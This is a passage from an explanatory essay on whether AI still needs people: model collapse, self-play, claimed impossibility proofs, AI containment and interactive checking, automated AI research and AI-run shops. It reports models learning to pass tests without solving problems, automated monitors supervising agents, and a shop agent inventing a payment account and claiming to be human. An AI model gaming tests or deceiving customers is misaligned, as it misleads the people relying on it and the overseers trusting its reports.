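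Work from 2026 has moved towards identifying who is harmed by model collapse and what is lost. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that, in networks of models that learn from one another, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data trace back only to stable sources. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports the argument that collapse may affect languages with little written material earlier and more severely. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of a rare category will fall below a set level.

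So the experiments show that a model needs an anchor outside its own output, but not that it needs a constant supply of human data. A fixed archive of human writing can be that anchor. But an archive goes out of date, because it contains nothing about next year's prices, slang or diseases.

### Rules, tests and instruments

DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, trained only on its own games without its performance collapsing. It started with the rules of chess and random moves. After each game, it adjusted its neural network to predict the winner better and to prefer the moves its search had favoured, then played again. It later beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, with 28 wins and 72 draws in 100 games.

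AlphaZero could learn from its own games without degrading because the rules of chess decided who won each one. Bad moves lost, which kept its play from drifting toward a mistaken idea of good chess. It needed no information beyond the rules, which already determine the best move in every position, although working out all of those moves would take an impossible amount of computing. Self-play used computing time to improve AlphaZero's skill. Samuel's checkers program had done some of this half a century earlier.

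Developers have since applied the idea to language models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which began as a model that had already learned from a vast amount of text. It then attempted mathematics and programming problems without being given worked solutions. Software compared its answers with the known ones or ran its code against tests, and training reinforced the reasoning that had led to success. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. A few months later, *Absolute Zero*, a paper by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, described a method that didn't need human-written problems either. The model set itself small programming puzzles, and software checked its answers by running Python code.

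Proof checkers do the same job for mathematics. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows logically. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, learned by searching for proofs that Lean would accept. No checker can settle every mathematical question, but a proof that passes is correct even if no person reads it.

Chess and mathematics are unusual because their answers follow from the rules. The boiling point of a new compound can't be worked out that way, so a person or an instrument has to measure it. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed recipes for making a protein outside living cells, an automated laboratory tested them, and the measurements went back to the model for the next round. They reported a 40% cut in production cost. The new information about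 the world came from the laboratory's instruments. The model's internal settings stayed the same, so this was not training in the strict sense, but developers could train on such measurements.

All of these language-model systems started from human text, so none of them shows that a machine could have done without it from the beginning. Automatic checks can also be poor, because programmers write tests for the cases they think of, and a model rewarded for passing those tests may learn to do so without solving the problem. Nobody has a reliable automatic check for much of what people use language models for, such as giving advice or writing a novel.

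### What people want

Some information can come only from people, such as whether a joke amuses them, whether a divorce settlement seems fair to both sides, or how much privacy they would give up for a cheaper phone. They can supply it by answering questions, and they also supply it without meaning to whenever they click or buy something. Someone whose clicks train a model takes part in the system but has no say in its goals.

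A system therefore needs continued input from people to serve them, because their wants change, but it doesn't need that input merely to run. Wiener illustrated this with a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, since humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough experience. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what people wanted for their country, it might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". More practice would only make it better at winning by those rules. In his milder example, a factory is told to make as many bottles as possible, and its owner might go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

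## A claimed proof that computers cannot match human thought

If people were necessary only as suppliers of data, a better source of data could replace them. A theorem would be a firmer guarantee, because engineers can't work around a limit that holds for every possible program. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level thinking by machine learning. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to do it.

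### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Dr. Ingenia, the engineer, works under ideal conditions and can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of up to *n* zeros and ones, with a behaviour *b* that a person might show in it. The pairs come from a distribution 𝒟 that captures how people behave. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of length at most *K* that behaves roughly as people do.

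"Roughly" sets a very low bar. Let |*B*| be the number of possible behaviours and |*B*ₛ| the number that a person might show in situation *s*. The program must pick a human behaviour with a probability of at least

|*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If people might give 10 of 1,000 possible replies to a question, guessing works 1% of the time, and a program that succeeded 1.1% of the time could pass. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n* as situations get longer. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success meets the same condition.

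A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*³. For an input of length 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish them. A problem is intractable if no method keeps the number of steps within a fixed power of *n*, although small cases may still be easy.

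The theorem concerns a kind of intractability called NP-hardness. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any in NP. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives sudoku as an example of a problem in NP, since checking a finished grid is easy but filling in a very large one seems to require much trial and error. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it, and the theorem depends on that belief.

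The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of *n* bits, each with a one-bit label, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

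Now suppose that some fast method, *M*, solves AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give *M* the labelled strings, as though the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
2. Run *M* many times and test each program it produces on fresh strings.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

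If a perfect program exists, *M* must eventually produce something better than chance, and if none exists, *M* has nothing to find. *M* would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that *M* cannot exist. They infer that any AI system people build will be wrong in "exponentially many situations" and is at best a decoy, however human it seems. They extend this to single abilities such as language and reasoning, and to attempts to assemble a mind from parts learned separately.

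### Human data and arbitrary data

The proof's first step is its weak point, because *M* only has to learn human behaviour, but the proof lets its labels come from any source that a fast program can imitate. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the symbol 𝒟 stands for human behaviour in the informal argument and for an arbitrary distribution in the proof. The labels might come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly reverse it. A method that is very good at learning how people talk could still be useless at predicting those labels. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, but computer scientists have known that since the 1980s.

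Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks machines can already do. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the argument would imply that no machine can learn to classify them. Machines have done so since 2012. The same argument would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

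The claimed proof goes wrong because a problem that is hard in general can still have easy special cases. For example, seating wedding guests so that no two enemies share a table is NP-hard in general, but it is easy with only two tables, because seating a guest at one table forces all of that guest's enemies to the other. Guerzhoy makes the same point with a standard problem in logic.

In a partial reply reported by Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues stress that the proof uses only data that a fast program can generate, not completely arbitrary data. But hash functions also satisfy that condition, so it doesn't bring the proof any closer to human behaviour. A better defence might be that a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include the person's written working, learning may become much easier.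 If they leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, no learner could succeed, including a person who saw only the coded messages.

The theorem therefore does not establish its conclusion. Repairing it would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and a proof that learning this behaviour in particular is hard. The proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that suit a learner to its subject. Image-recognition networks succeeded partly because their design assumes that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Children learn to behave like people within a couple of decades, so at least one kind of learner has suitable assumptions, though evolution took a very long time to produce it. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that engineers will find equivalent assumptions. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that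 nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

### Gödel's theorem and the mind

An older argument starts from an undisputed theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply mechanically. Any consistent system containing basic arithmetic has a sentence, *G*, that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". The system can't prove *G* without contradicting itself, so *G* is true.

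The philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that a computer can prove only what its formal system allows, whereas a person can see that *G* is true. He concluded that no computer could be equivalent to a human mind. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He suggested that the brain relies on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate.

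The standard answer, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that a person can see only that *G* is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent, and nobody could tell this by inspecting a program complicated enough to reason like a mathematician. Experts misjudge the consistency of even much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent decades building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in 1902.

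The argument also proves less about people than it seems to. Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence," but that doesn't make their minds superior to his. Alan Turing had already pointed out that Gödel's result limits machines that never make mistakes. Mathematicians guess, make errors and correct them, and a computer can be programmed to do the same. Most logicians reject Lucas's conclusion for reasons like these.

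### Simulating a brain

In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed the principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch described a universal quantum computer that could. If the principle is right and a brain is a finite physical system, a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, contrary to the claimed proof.

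Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, object that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. Penrose, for one, would deny it. Landgrebe and Smith add that a simulation needs to start from the exact state of the brain, roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and of its surroundings. Storing one bit per particle would fill more than 12 trillion one-terabyte drives. The principle also doesn't show how to find a smaller program that thinks like a person, so it can't refute van Rooij and colleagues, who accept that thinking is a form of computation and deny only that anyone can find the right program in a reasonable time.

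Landgrebe and Smith also argue that computers cannot match human thought. They say that a person and the surrounding world form a system too changeable for mathematics to model adequately, so a machine that learns from past examples has no guarantee of coping with new ones. But people learn from the past too, and they have no such guarantee. The argument also assumes that a machine must model the whole system to do what a person does, whereas aircraft fly without modelling birds.

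### Good enough to take the job

If someone repaired the Ingenia theorem, it would establish that no feasible method of learning produces human-like behaviour, even roughly, across the full range of situations. Displacing people requires much less. A chess engine might do badly on a test of human likeness because it plays moves that no human would choose, but it still beats human players. Cotra's thresholds depend on output, so a machine can reach all of them without resembling a person.

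A Radboud University news item reports that researchers including van Rooij and Guest compare AI models to tide tables. People made these tables long before they understood the tides, and nobody thinks the tables explain them. The comparison is a fair warning to scientists who treat AI models as theories of the mind. But a ship's captain needs only the table, not an explanation of the tides. The theorem would protect people mainly in work where a human response is itself the product, such as taking part in a psychology experiment.

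Van Rooij and colleagues argue that companies can replace workers with AI only by adding many hidden, badly paid workers. Where this is true, people still participate, and the system may depend on them. But this observation about how companies operate doesn't follow from the theorem, and the number of hidden workers could fall as the systems improve.

Tests of software engineering have not clearly shown any such limit. The best systems were scoring around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Its auditors had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions and so made models look worse than they were. Models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which made them look better.

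Landgrebe and Smith take such problems as reason to distrust benchmarks, and they note that leading models scored only about 23% on a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out in September 2025. By February 2026, OpenAI had reported about 57% for its model GPT-5.3-Codex. That is the company's own figure for a narrow kind of work, but the increase doesn't look like models running into a fixed limit.

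No benchmark result could refute this theorem, because it describes how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, and any benchmark has a fixed size. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show whether the difficulty begins at the size of an accountant's job or far beyond it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a June post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect from a fast method for every NP problem, while encryption remains unbroken. Guerzhoy's objection suggests that this is because practical problems usually have patterns a learner can use, whereas designers of encryption take care to leave none.

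### Can anyone prove that a program is safe?

Theory does not guarantee people control over machines either. Ideally, a checker would examine any AI program before it ran and determine whether it would do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that no such general checker is possible.

The argument relies on Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any harmless program, one could write a new program that runs it to the end and then does something harmful. The new program does harm only if the original stops. If a perfect checker for harmful programs existed, checking the new program would therefore also reveal whether the original stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

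This is a worst-case result, and it has the same weakness as the Ingenia theorem. It rules out a checker that works on every program, but engineers need one that works on the programs they run. They can write programs that are easy to check. For example, a program with no loops always stops. A cautious checker can also return "don't know", and the operator can refuse to run anything the checker doesn't approve, though this would reject some harmless programs. An operator can also switch a machine off after an hour without predicting what it would have done next.

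A checker this cautious might return "don't know" for every useful modern AI model. A language model, for example, consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody arranged them to make checking easy. The theorem does not settle whether engineers can build a better checker.

A more encouraging result is that a weak checker can verify the answers of a much stronger prover. For example, a child can check a sudoku grid that took an expert an hour to solve. Checking can work even when the checker could not recognise the right answer alone. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she is always right. If they don't, she can only guess,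 and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that a fast checker can use random questions to verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution took. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Solving it may be far beyond the checker, but the checker only needs to catch a false answer.

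This lets people check machines that are more capable than they are, at least when a claim is precise enough for questions to expose a lie. "This merger will be good for customers" is not precise enough. The theorem also doesn't require the checker to be a person, since a laptop can generate the random questions. Nor does it require anyone to run the check, so a company in a hurry can skip it.

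## AI research done by AI

Nothing in physics or the theory of computing requires an industry to keep people involved, so the important question is how far real industries have moved towards operating without them. AI research is the first to examine because a model that is good at it can help build a better model, which may in turn be even better at AI research.

The removal test measures how far output would fall if nobody could work. By this test, AI research in 2026 seems to depend completely on people. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that if huge teams of AI agents replaced every researcher and engineer, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she allows that tens of thousands of agents writing dreadful code might push the field forward a little over some years. Since no company is likely to run the test, the evidence must come from indirect measures.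 *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that this evidence depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

### What the companies count

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. "Leads" refers to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

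Suppose a training run keeps crashing. If a researcher tells Claude which records to read and checks each step, the work is at AL3. If she describes the problem and reviews only the finished fix, it is at AL4. At AL5, Claude would notice the crash, fix it and put the fix into use without her. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

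The rating method is open to doubt. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that Anthropic sampled 20% of activity each week in July and that an agent built on Claude catalogued 15,000 tasks, so Claude helped determine how much of the work it had done. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A rater biased in Claude's favor could inflate the 26%, but it could explain the rise from under 1% only if the bias had grown much stronger in six months.

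Even a perfect rating would not show whether the research passes the removal test, because the index measures shares of work. A person thought of each AL4 task and judged the result. If those people left, the 26% of work rated AL4 would probably stop along with the other 74%.

The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting every eight hours an agent runs as a workday, even if the agent spends them on a bad idea. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the people's. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this shows how much work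 OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Because the figure covers only successes, it doesn't show how many tasks the agents failed even with help. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction, so an agent can meet it while still needing help on a day's work.

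Supervision is becoming automated too. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor checked all their actions before execution. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people, so humans still review some transcripts, but software selects which ones.

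### Two rejected papers

The companies' figures don't show whether agents can do the parts of research that take judgement. Agents are already good at repeating other people's work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. It is harder to test whether agents can find something new, because a model may have seen the answer in training.

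In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how a model for tables of data could detect that new data differ from the data it learned from. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running its model, and access to the web and to powerful processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

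The researchers gave the agents' papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering was much better than these scores suggest. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

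The agents showed poor judgement. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' own, but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and kept the same design. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

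Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Conference reviewing is erratic too. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. But scores of 1 and 2 leave little doubt, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Anthropic has since built stronger models, which Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested.

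They also admit they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended in this way. Much of it may consist of raising a measurable score, where an agent can try a thousand changes and keep whatever works. If so, agents that can't write a good conference paper could still do most of the work that improves the models.

### The slowest step

Even agents that did all the engineering would speed research up by less than one might expect. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and machines take over a share *p* of the work and do it *k* times as fast. The project now takes 100 × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) days, so

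speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If machines take over 90% of the work, it gives the following:

| Machines' speed (*k*) | Machine days | Human days | Speed-up | People's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 92% |
| no limit | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

If humans do 10 days of the work in a 100-day project, faster machines can speed it up at most tenfold. Speeding up the human steps matters more as the machines get faster. Halving the time those steps take would save five days out of 100 at the start. Once the machines are 100 times as fast, it would save five days out of 10.9 and nearly double the speed of the whole project. Human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude has produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude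 writes 80% of its own code*.

By the same arithmetic, a company has a strong reason to remove the human steps. If machines learned to do the last tenth of the work at 100 times human speed, the project would shrink from 10.9 days to one, and people's share of the time would fall from 92% to zero. People can therefore seem most necessary shortly before they are no longer needed. The company could also cut back a human step, for instance by reviewing only one change in ten, and the formula would show a gain in speed whether or not the step had been catching serious mistakes.

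It is uncertain whether machines can learn the last steps. In the Kirgis experiments, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. A reviewer that reliably recognised good research could be used to train agents to produce it, much as AlphaZero learned from games scored by the rules of chess. But both papers were bad, so the experiments don't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise good research or would reject any paper.

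*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power for experiments among the likely bottlenecks in AI research, and cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs. A shortage of chips would slow human and machine researchers alike, so it wouldn't guarantee anyone a job.

### Has the pace doubled?

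Anthropic has set a warning line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this line. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Newer evidence casts doubt on that finding. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its best estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic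 no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks and includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts growth at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI.

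There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR warns that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

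Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal polls, where users of the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. The formula suggests another reason for the gap, since a person can write code 12 times as fast and still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. By the same formula, if AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work, it has to make that part only 2.25 times as fast to double the speed of the whole.

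METR's figures allow a rough version of the removal test. With the old pace set at 1 and the present pace at 2, removing AI would reduce the pace to about 1.2, a loss of 40%, if AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The real loss would be larger, because researchers already used AI before October 2025. Cotra guesses that removing the people would reduce the pace to zero within weeks. Parity would require agents working alone to outpace people working alone, which on these numbers means sustaining up to 60% of the present pace without human help.

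A doubled pace need not keep doubling. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Progress in algorithms has been enormous, cutting the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 over seven years. They ask whether the loop could go on accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. It could if the product of three quantities exceeded 1:

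(progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Using the limited data available, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at 9%, which puts the product of the elasticities at about 0.6. An outside push of 1 would then produce a further 0.6, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 including the original push. The loop would multiply the effect of every new researcher and chip but would fade without them. If the gain per point were 12%, the total would be 5, and at 15% it would have no limit.

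Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and they see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising. The figure doesn't conflict with METR's doubling, because Anthropic keeps adding staff and chips. The two figures aren't fully independent, because Cunningham works at METR, which also helped fund the paper.

### Hidden people and missing referees

Measures of what an AI did can miss the work people did before it started. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, a record of Claude's work could leave out most of the human work behind the result.

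Claude may still have seen something the group had missed. The removal test depends on whether it would have found the system without those four years of work, and an argument over credit can't settle that. Anthropic's index can also miss earlier human work, because an AL4 rating starts from a person's instruction, and a one-line instruction may be the product of a month's thought.

In mathematics, by contrast, software is openly taking over the human job of checking proofs. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. A referee who spent a week on each would need almost fourteen years to review them all. But many include proofs in Lean, the proof checker that AlphaProof learned from, so software can check whether those proofs are correct. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning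 that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement captures what mathematicians meant by it, or whether the theorem is worth knowing. People still have to make these judgements, but doing so can take far less time than checking a long proof line by line. Most questions in AI research have no equivalent of Lean. Benchmarks can show that a change raised a score, but Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were weakest where no score was available.

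### Forecasts and doubts

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy, where machines alone make at least some progress, within a couple of years, and would not be totally shocked if it already had. She puts parity a couple of years after that and supremacy, where people only slow the work down, within a further year. The last interval is short because, at parity, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. Chess took at least ten years to go from parity to supremacy, but its engines did not design their successors.

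In November 2026 Cotra, now at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. thezvi quotes her remark in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that assistance turns smoothly into autonomy. A company can double its pace while its agents still cannot run the research for a week, so crossing a speed threshold is weak evidence of how close the field is to adequacy.

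Sceptics make three arguments. First, ideas tend to get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, and the limited studies of software suggest the same. Second, an acceleration could be brief. If AI improves one part of training but not another equally necessary part, the unimproved part comes to take up most of the resources, as the human days do in the table above. Third, AI could become very good at tuning algorithms without getting much better at work whose results are hard to check.

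These arguments make endless acceleration less likely, but they don't guarantee people a permanent role. If ideas get harder to find, they get harder for people to find too. The sceptics' recent forecasts have also been too low. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

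Anthropic has described a future between stalled progress and full automation, in which people keep directing the work and a company of 100 people does work that now takes 10,000 or even 100,000. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on this path. People would keep control, but very few of them would take part.

That is close to how the companies describe their work today. OpenAI reported in September that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning was a minimal share of its agents' output. METR found in November that Anthropic's researchers use its models mainly as assistants, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that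 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summed up METR's view as saying AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Research currently requires judging significance, and a company would have good reason to hand that task to machines once they did it well. It could still reserve setting priorities and approving results for people, whatever machines can do. But a person's approval is only as useful as their understanding of the work. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday, a researcher who spent the whole day reviewing would have about two and a half hours to check each eight hours of agents' work.

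## Companies run by AI agents

Anthropic and OpenAI use agents inside companies that people run. Since 2025, a few experiments have gone further and put an agent in charge of the business, with people doing the physical work it asks for. These trials give some idea of what a company still needs people for when an agent manages it.

### A fridge, a boutique and a café

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real settings, let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. When the fridge needed filling, it emailed Andon Labs, whose staff did the work. They also acted as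 the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It sold tungsten cubes, a fad among the staff, below cost because it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense because almost every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also spent a night and a morning claiming to be a human who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

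By December, the business had spread to New York and London and rarely had a loss-making week, according to the second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models and could see what it had paid for each item. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. An AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its arrival, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

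People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Anthropic had given Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked each purchase. Other people stepped in when things went wrong. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* put more pressure on a version they tried in their newsroom. It started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism.

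In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by an AI agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna designed the brand, chose the books and candles, and interviewed staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that people signed the lease and helped with permits, and that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and found an employee only at the last minute.

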